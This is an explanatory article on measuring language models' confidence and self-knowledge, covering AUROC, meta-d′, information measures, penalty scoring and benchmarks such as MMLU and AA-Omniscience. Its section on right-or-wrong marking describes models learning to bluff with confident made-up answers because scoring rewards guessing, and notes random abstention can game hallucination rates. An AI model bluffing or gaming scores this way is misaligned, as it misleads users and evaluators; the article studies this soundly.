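In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) found real models like the three in the example. They were small decision models, which choose from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. Bailo tested them on 600 questions about what to do next in the video game Doom, such as whether to attack an enemy or open a door. A choice counted as right if it matched a rule-based expert's. Five of the models had accuracies between 54% and 60%, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89.

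Differences in AUROC mattered in practice. Bailo replaced each model's least confident 30% of choices with those of a larger reasoning model. The higher a model's AUROC, the more this improved on replacing a random 30%, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

The highest AUROC, 0.89, reflected differences between kinds of situation rather than knowledge of individual errors. The model was right 98% of the time when it should have fought an enemy and never right when it should have headed for the exit, and its confidence was high in fights and low at exits. When Bailo compared right and wrong answers only within the same kind of situation, the model's AUROC fell to 0.52, about chance. Two models with low overall AUROCs, 0.60 and 0.61, scored 0.77 and 0.74 on this stricter comparison.

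If its first 60 questions were all about history and the other 40 all about chemistry, Model A could also get its AUROC of 0.786 just by being less confident about chemistry. An evaluator who wants evidence about individual answers therefore has to calculate AUROC within each subject as well.

The order of the options also mattered. When Bailo shuffled them, the highest AUROC among the five fell from 0.89 to 0.72.

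### Why sensitivity depends on the task

Bailo compares AUROCs only between models of similar accuracy, because AUROC tends to rise when a model is better at the task itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, explains why. The theory is simplest for tasks with two possible answers.

Suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model a certain amount of evidence that it is positive, expressed as a single number. The numbers for positive sentences form a bell curve, and those for negative sentences form another of the same width, centred lower. The model answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means the model is better at telling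 the two kinds of sentence apart.

Nobody can observe this evidence directly, but researchers can estimate d′ from the model's answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it calls positive. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2.

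Suppose the model bases its confidence on how far the evidence is from the cut-off. If the curves are far apart, most right answers lie well away from the cut-off. Errors happen only when the evidence falls on the wrong side, usually close to the cut-off, so the model is less confident in them. If the curves coincide, d′ is 0, every right answer is a lucky guess, and nothing about the evidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

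Even a model that uses its evidence perfectly can therefore only reach a certain AUROC, which depends on d′. With a cut-off midway between the curves and a continuous confidence scale, its AUROC would be 0.5 when d′ is 0 (50% accuracy), about 0.66 when d′ is 1 (69% accuracy) and about 0.80 when d′ is 2 (84% accuracy). An AUROC of 0.66 could be the best possible result on a hard task or a mediocre result on an easy one.

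Experiments on people confirm the pattern. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined 17 measures using data from two-choice visual tasks. AUROC rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest versions of the tasks, although participants presumably did not become better at judging themselves when the images became clearer.

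### A tempting shortcut

One way to apply this theory to confidence is to put confidence judgements into the formula for d′. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did this with trivia questions in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked each model a question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The hit rate was the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know the answer to, and the false-alarm rate was the share of wrongly answered questions that it claimed to know the answer to. Psychologists call the result type 2 d′ because it concerns a judgement about a judgement.

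Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results on 90.71% of questions, the highest rate among three commercial models. But its type 2 d′ was the lowest, at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Park and colleagues' published percentages imply that Gemini claimed to know the answer to about 88% of the questions it got wrong, compared with about 53% for Claude. Gemini's claims matched its results so often mostly because it answered nearly everything correctly and claimed to know nearly everything.

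Fleming and Lau warned against type 2 d′ in 2014. The formula assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. Confidence cannot follow such curves if the evidence for the task does, because the cut-off for choosing an answer splits each evidence curve into right and wrong answers. As a result, type 2 d′ can change just because someone becomes more willing to express confidence. Gemini expressed confidence 96% of the time and Claude 82%, so some of the gap between their scores may come from this flaw. The gap between 88% and 53% does not depend on the formula, although Claude also expressed confidence in fewer of its right answers.

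### Meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

Meta-d′, a measure that psychologists introduced in 2012, avoids this problem by working backwards from the confidence ratings. The researcher imagines an ideal observer that bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answers. For any given d′, the theory predicts how often this observer would give each confidence rating to right answers and to wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ whose predictions best match the real ratings when the cut-off is kept in the same relative position.

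Meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, so dividing one by the other gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency, called the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows. At 0.7, about 30% of that evidence is lost before the confidence rating. Liu and colleagues explain that a ratio above 1 suggests that confidence draws on information that did not go into the answer. For example, a person may notice just after answering that they misread the question.

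Servajean and Servajean calculated the M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, rating its confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. The M-ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, so no model was ideal, but every model's confidence tracked its accuracy. The table shows five of the nine results.

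| Model and task | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Judging by AUROC, GPT-5 monitored itself much better on the first task than on the second. But its M-ratio was nearly the same on both, which suggests that its AUROC was higher on the first task because that task was easier. In the last two rows, DeepSeek has the higher AUROC but Mistral has the higher M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair, which differs in both model and task, to show how such a comparison can go wrong. When they compared different models on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed.

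Signal detection theory also separates a model's ability from its caution. The cut-off is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is 0 when the model favours neither answer. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 shifted its cut-off away from the risky answer in every task. On positive and negative sentences, c went from 0.25 with no warning to −0.63 or 0.93, depending on which answer was risky. The other two models usually did the same, but shifted less. The warnings did not clearly change d′ in 23 of 27 comparisons. This suggests the models mainly changed their answers where the evidence was weak, since switching answers at random would have lowered d′.

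### Where the M-ratio fails

Rahnev found that the M-ratio depends far less on task difficulty than AUROC does, and still recommends it as a default for research on people. But it becomes unstable when d′ is small, because calculating it then requires dividing by a number close to zero. It was also unreliable over time. People's scores on different days had a correlation of only 0.42, with 400 answers per day.

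The theory behind the M-ratio also assumes that all questions are about equally hard. Experimenters can arrange this with images by fixing their contrast, but sentences and exam questions vary in difficulty. Rahnev notes that mixing easy and hard items tends to inflate the M-ratio, because confidence can then track each item's difficulty. The ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral may therefore be too high. Rahnev advises against assuming that a ratio below 1 means lost information or that one above 1 means extra information.

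A more basic problem is that ordinary d′ requires two bell curves, one for each possible answer, and most benchmark questions do not have exactly two possible answers. MMLU questions have four options, and an open question such as "Who painted this?" has no fixed list of answers.

Some researchers get round this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories. Dai and Wang did so with six models on MMLU, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions, and reported M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. However, they calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the models' confidence ratings. Cacioli objects that such a ratio compares the confidence data with itself and stays close to 1 whatever the model's efficiency. He used a similar method in an earlier version of his own paper but dropped it.

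Dai and Wang's ratios fall well below 1, but their results support the substance of the objection. Dividing their average meta-d′ by their average M-ratio gives a d′ between 1.9 and 2.0 for every model, although the models' accuracies range from 68% to 81%. A d′ that barely changes with accuracy cannot correct for differences in ability. The M-ratio also ranks the six models in the same order as AUROC.

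### Measuring confidence as information

Another approach needs no bell curves and works with any number of possible answers. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The unit is the bit, and a 50–50 chance has an uncertainty of exactly one bit. If a is the share of answers that are right, the uncertainty before seeing any confidence ratings is

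H = −a × log₂(a) − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

All three models in the running example are right 70% of the time, so H is 0.88 bits. For Model A's high-confidence answers, 90% of which are right, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. For its low-confidence answers, 40% of which are right, it rises to 0.97 bits. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.67 bits. Knowing Model A's confidence therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.21 bits, a quantity Dayan calls meta-I. Meta-I is also 0.21 bits for Model C, but 0 for Model B.

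Unlike the M-ratio, meta-I gives credit for useful detail in confidence ratings. A person who can tell answers with an 82% chance of being right from those with an 88% chance scores higher than one who lumps them together. But scores also depend on how many levels of confidence the researcher distinguishes, and with few answers at each level, chance patterns look like information. Researchers can correct for these chance patterns by shuffling the confidence ratings among the answers, recalculating the score, and subtracting the result from the original.

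Meta-I also doesn't show whether higher confidence goes with higher or lower accuracy. If Model A swapped its two confidence levels, so that it was more confident where it did worse, its meta-I would still be 0.21 bits, but its AUROC would fall to 0.214, revealing the reversal.

Dayan suggests turning meta-I into a measure of efficiency by dividing it by one of two quantities. The first is the meta-I of an ideal observer with the same d′, so the evaluator again needs a d′. The second is H, the total uncertainty, which an evaluator can calculate for any kind of question. Model A's meta-I is 24% of H.

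Dividing by H corrects only partly for ability. By Dayan's figures, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would remove 0.052 of 0.89 bits, or about 6%, because the evidence for its answers is weak. Its M-ratio would still be 1. A low percentage on an open question can therefore mean that a model monitors itself badly or that it has little evidence for its answers.

### Four models on trivia questions

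Cacioli calculated this percentage for four small open models. Each model answered 8,000 trivia and search-style questions at each of seven temperature settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer.

On the trivia questions at a standard temperature, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct for the basic version of Llama 3, but only 15% for Gemma 2, the most accurate of the four models. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for every model. Accuracy can also change within a single model while sensitivity stays nearly the same. Raising the temperature lowered the accuracy of all four, but the information in their confidence hardly changed for three of them.

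Cacioli also measured how much accuracy each model gained by abstaining on the half of the questions where it was least confident. The basic version of Llama 3 rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma 2 rose from 62.7% to 80.1%. An earlier version of the paper reported a rank correlation of 0.80 between the information measure and this gain. After Cacioli corrected errors in the marking, the correlation rose to 1.00.

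With only four models, the two rankings had a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly by luck. The measure and the gain also summarise the same data on confidence and correctness, so they were likely to agree. AUROC also ranked the models in the same order. A less accurate model has more room to improve. If the basic Llama 3 had ranked its answers perfectly, it would have gained 47.8 points. It gained 26.3, or 55% of that. The version trained to follow instructions gained 24.4 of a possible 41.6 points, or 59%. By this standard its confidence was more useful than the basic version's, and the rankings no longer match perfectly.

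The marking errors mattered more than the choice of measure. Cacioli's original program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often rejected correct answers within longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's model gained 13.3 points in accuracy but fell from first to third place in how informative its confidence was. Cacioli also withdrew the claim that less accurate models had more informative confidence.

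Such grading mistakes affect every measure described here, as do the faulty questions in MMLU. In a further check of seven models, people judged that 18.4% of the answers the corrected grading program still rejected were right. This rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others, which is enough to distort a close comparison between models on any of these measures.

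## Why does right-or-wrong marking reward guessing?

MMLU gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If two models can answer the same questions without guessing, the one that guesses on the rest will usually score higher than the one that responds "I don't know".

Let p be the chance that an answer is right. On average, answering earns

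p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

marks and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above 0. Even a blind guess on a four-option question is worth a quarter of a mark, as Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out. Open questions offer worse odds, but the conclusion is the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, which under this scoring rule is still worth more than "I don't know".

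Model A from the previous section got 54 of its 60 high-confidence answers right, but only 16 of its 40 low-confidence answers. If it abstained on those 40 questions, it would make 6 errors instead of 30, and its score would fall from 70% to 54%.

A scoring rule affects models only through the people who build them. According to Ravikumar, developers sometimes train models on the kind of questions found in a benchmark, with the marks as the reward, and they also use benchmark scores to choose which models to release. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) survive the later stages of training.

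"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces falsehoods to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but right-or-wrong marking gives that reply no credit. The paper derives which strategy scores best, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks.

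### A penalty that sets a threshold

Deducting marks for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) marks for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

marks. This is above 0 when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

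With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 marks. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 marks on average, so it is worth giving. One with a 70% chance loses 0.2 marks on average. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are worth the same. The penalty is 1 mark for t = 0.5 and 9 marks for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues' paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would really set the threshold at two-thirds.)

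An evaluator can set the same threshold without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores p on average and abstaining scores t, so answering is again better only when p > t. The two scales rank models identically, because multiplying any score on the negative-marking scale by (1 − t) and adding t gives the score on this one.

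Suppose the three models from the previous section face t = 0.75 and each answers only when its own confidence is above 75%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the first 60 questions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on the other 40 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Right answers given | 54 | 0 | 70 |
| Wrong answers given | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Marks with a penalty of 3 | 36 | 0 | −20 |
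| Marks with 0.75 for abstaining | 84 | 75 | 70 |

All three models would score 70% on accuracy. Under this rule, Model A does best because its confidence is accurate and separates its good answers from its bad ones. Model B's confidence does not separate them, so it declines every question. Model C ranks its answers as well as Model A does, but its inflated confidence leads it to answer 40 questions it should have declined. The rule rewards both metacognitive sensitivity and calibration.

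School examiners have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. For language models, they add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise a model has no basis for choosing when to answer, because the right threshold depends on the size of the penalty. Stating the threshold also lets an evaluator repeat the questions at several thresholds and test directly whether the model adjusts. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring added to the main benchmarks rather than to new ones.

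### Ten benchmarks and one partial exception

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks treat "I don't know". The ten include MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), BIG-Bench Hard, and tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine of the ten mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies on a scale from 1 to 10. A reply that admits ignorance can get some credit, but Kalai and colleagues note that under the grading instructions it may still score lower than a "fair" reply that contains made-up facts. Four of the ten benchmarks, including WildBench, use language models as graders. This further rewards bluffing, because these graders sometimes accept confident wrong answers.

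Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, collects a confidence score with every answer, but its main score is the share of right answers, which confidence does not affect.

### A benchmark that deducts marks

AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The main score is

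100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly right answers count as 0. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

A penalty of one mark corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, but the instructions don't state it. They tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and add that abstaining is better than being wrong. If a model applied a 90% threshold instead, it would lose marks on average by declining questions it had a 60% chance of getting right.

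Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above 0. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have come fourth.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of AA-Omniscience with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Scores in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are far higher, and a different model leads on each of the three measures.

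| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among all those it did not get right, which also include questions where it abstained or gave a partly right answer.

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, got 68% right and about 22% wrong. Gemini scores higher because a wrong answer loses as many marks as a right one gains. If a wrong answer lost less than about half a mark, Claude would be ahead. No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer.

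### Knowledge and self-knowledge in one number

A net score combines how much a model knows with how well it judges what it knows. Suppose one model gets 54% of the questions right and answers 88% of the rest wrongly. Its net score is 54 − 0.88 × 46, or about 13.5. Another gets 43% right and answers 58% of the rest wrongly, for a net score of about 10. The second model declines to answer a much larger share of the questions it doesn't get right, but it ranks lower because it knows less.

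The first round of AA-Omniscience had real cases like this. Grok 4 got 39% right with a hallucination rate of 64%, for a net score of about 0. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right with a hallucination rate of 26%, for a net score of about −6. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems that can look up answers to the questions the model declines.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing questions at random, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily show better self-knowledge. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. The table compares answering every question with two ways of abstaining on half.

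| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Abstains on 50 questions at random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 33% |
| Abstains on the 50 it doubts most | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 17% |

Abstaining at random on half the questions cuts the hallucination rate by two-thirds without any self-knowledge. The net score does not reward this here, but it would on a harder test. A model that gets 30 right and 70 wrong has a net score of −40, and random abstention on half the questions raises this to −20. Most models in the first round scored below 0, so random abstention would have raised their scores too.

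Artificial Analysis also ranks models by an Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Weighting the two separately doesn't remove the problem. For the model in the table, random abstention lowers the index by 2.5 points through lower accuracy but raises it by about 3.3 through the lower hallucination rate.

To separate caution from self-knowledge, an evaluator needs to know how the model would have answered the questions it skipped. One way to find out is to ask the same questions again and forbid abstention. If the model answers the skipped questions as accurately as the others, it was not choosing well when to abstain.

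### Other ways to mark a multiple-choice test

Teachers have devised many alternatives to right-or-wrong marking. In August 2026, *Check The Scoreboard* compared six of them on 31 models, using questions from MMLU, ARC (an easier school science test) and SuperGPQA (a harder graduate-level test). In the table, n is the number of answer options.

| Scheme | What the model does | Marks |
|---|---|---|
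| Negative marking | Picks an option or abstains | 1 if right, −1/(n − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining |
| Confidence-based marking | Picks an option and rates its confidence | Low: 1 or 0. Medium: 2 or −2. High: 3 or −6 |
| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Share of wrong options listed, but 0 if the right one is among them |
| Elimination with a penalty | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | 1/(n − 1) for each wrong option, −1 for the right one |
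| Point allocation | Gives each option a probability | Brier score |
| Answer until correct | Tries again after each error | More for fewer attempts |

The first two schemes ranked the models in much the same order as accuracy did. The other four changed the ranking more than rewording the ordinary instructions did.

The arithmetic of negative marking may explain why the two schemes closest to Kalai and colleagues' proposal made so little difference. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a mark, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 25%. A blind guess then scores zero on average, but any better guess still raises the expected score. A model with accuracy a that never abstains scores (4a − 1)/3, so negative marking doesn't change the ranking of such models, and on ARC and MMLU the models rarely abstained.

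Confidence-based marking sets more demanding thresholds. An answer with chance p of being right earns p marks on average at low confidence, 4p − 2 at medium and 9p − 6 at high. Medium is the best choice when p is between 67% and 80%, and high is best above that. But every model mostly stated high confidence on the two easier tests. A model that always does so averages 9a − 6 marks per question, where a is its accuracy, so its score again depends only on accuracy. Deducting marks changes the ranking only if models differ in how they express doubt.

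A changed ranking also does not mean that a scheme measures self-knowledge. Elimination tests whether a model knows which options are wrong, and answering until correct tests how it responds to feedback. Of the four schemes that shifted the ranking, only point allocation requires models to express confidence directly, and the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Answering until correct often agreed best with the rankings in LLM Arena, where users vote for the replies they prefer, but they may prefer a model for many reasons besides self-knowledge.

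The schemes did reveal differences in behaviour that accuracy hides. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, for instance, while Cohere's weaker Command-R+ often did.

### Telling models the threshold

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal in a later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They gave four leading models a rule that stated a threshold t and awarded t marks for abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that abstained every time. So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the first threshold, and fewer than 90% at the second.

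In a November 2026 study, Moon tested whether a rise in abstention shows that a model is following the rule at all. Moon asked 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of their training, 500 factual questions with different thresholds in the instructions. In half of the conditions, an extra line told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

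| | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models' knowledge and the marking rule were the same with and without the line, but an evaluator who compared only the 20% with the 91% might conclude that the models had become much better at recognising their limits.

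Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 0.75, the model abstained 24% of the time when Moon stated the rule as a penalty of three marks, and 35% and 10% of the time in two paraphrases. It abstained 55% of the time when the prompt gave no threshold and included a line inviting it to say if it didn't know.

Raising the threshold also had little effect on models with more room to abstain than those already abstaining on 93% of questions. Moon tested eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points.

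A model could also reasonably abstain at a constant rate if its confidence in nearly all its answers was below 50%. This is plausible for some of the models with the extra line, but it does not explain their behaviour without it, where they sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. A model that followed the rule and whose confidence in each answer stayed fixed would never do this. Such reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for one model, although the stated threshold might have changed the model's confidence.

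Moon then supplied the probability, so the models no longer had to judge their own answers. Each prompt contained the model's earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%", and the rule. At 80%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Some of them also relied on their own assessment of the answer, so the test did not fully isolate their use of the rule. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to judge their own answers, they still barely changed how often they abstained as the threshold changed.

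The models still abstained selectively. At 0.75 with the extra line, they answered only 9% of the questions but got 84% of those right. When Moon forbade abstention on the full set of 1,000 questions, they got between 35% and 61% right. This suggests they had some knowledge of which questions they could answer, but the wording largely determined how many they answered.

The models could also have answered more questions. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used the known results to calibrate the probability it gave to "true", and let a program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program gave 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the extra line, the models answered only 7% of the questions. The program earned more marks, but when Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another, it sometimes did worse than abstaining every time.

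Training did not reliably fix the problem either. Moon trained OLMo 3, one of the small models, to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

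## What happens when models are asked for confidence on the same questions?

Since 2022, researchers have often measured models' confidence in their answers to questions from MMLU, BIG-bench and similar benchmarks. Most models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but how much more depends on the subject and on how the evaluator measures confidence.

### The 2022 experiments

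GPT-3 was poorly calibrated on MMLU in 2020, but Anthropic's models did better two years later. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on MMLU and all of BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks. It labeled the answer options with letters and took the probability a model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that answer. The largest model was well calibrated on both benchmarks. Calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

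Calibration was worse in BIG-bench's default format, where the model has to write out the whole answer. It also got worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option of each MMLU question, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. To choose it, a model has to judge whether each of the other options is true, instead of only weighing them against one another as it can with ordinary options.

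Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer open questions and then judge whether each answer was true. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Without solved examples, P(True) was usually close to 50%, so it carried little information. With 20 solved examples, it was fairly well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

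Their other measure, P(IK), is the model's estimate, before it answers, of the probability that "I know" the answer. To train the model to make this estimate, the researchers had it answer each trivia question 30 times and used the fraction of correct answers as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two-thirds. They then added a small component to the network and trained the whole network to predict these targets from the questions alone. P(IK) therefore shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may differ from what it would say if asked.

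The table shows the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of task.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

When trained only on trivia, P(IK) still separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't on every unfamiliar task, though only weakly on three. Its calibration worsened more. On story completion, for instance, P(IK) was low for nearly every question.

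P(IK) also changed with new information. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

### Overconfidence in later models

Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants. Later researchers have usually tested chat models and asked them to state their confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models this way on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time.

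That gap of nine points depends on how hard the questions were. In one set, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was close. On average, they gave a 34% chance of being within one year of the truth, when life tables put it at about 10%. They gave an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92%. Their confidence changed with difficulty, but by too little. An evaluator could therefore make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by choosing harder or easier questions.

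*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models by Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence every time.

### Thirty-three models on MMLU

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, May 2026) is the broadest test of model confidence on MMLU's own questions. Cacioli sorted 56 of the 57 subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each group. The prompt asked 33 models for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, but did not ask them to reason first. Some runs stopped early, which left 46,157 usable answers.

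Accuracy ranged from 39% to 95%, and AUROC from 0.50 to 0.81. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for the highest accuracy, but Claude's AUROC was 0.81 and Gemini's was 0.73.

| Subject group | Average AUROC | Models for which it was best | Models for which it was worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
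| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Only the professional subjects, such as law, medicine and accounting, clearly stand out, and even their lead over factual recall could be chance. The differences among the other five groups could also be chance. Easier questions don't explain the lead, because the models were least accurate on the professional subjects. Cacioli's suggested explanation, which nobody has tested, is that professional answers often depend on a specific fact that the model either has or lacks, while in formal reasoning a series of plausible steps can end in a wrong answer.

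AUROC also rose from one model to the next in two different ways. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, it went from 0.57 to 0.77. The newer model corrected 83% of its predecessor's confident errors, but its average confidence was still 91% on questions it got wrong and the older model had got right. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC went from 0.71 to 0.80. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence on the remaining ones fell from 89% to 81%. Cacioli counts only the Claude case as better monitoring.

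An error in the first version of the study made GPT-oss-120B look far worse than it was. When Cacioli's program found no confidence figure in a reply, it recorded 50. This happened for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers and resulted in an AUROC of 0.53. Without the invented figures, the model's AUROC was 0.80.

### How an overall figure hides a weak subject

Suppose a model makes 20 errors in law, where its AUROC is 0.9, and five in physics, where it is 0.5. If the model is equally confident in its right answers in both subjects, its overall AUROC is the average weighted by errors: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. That score looks good even though the model's confidence in physics does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

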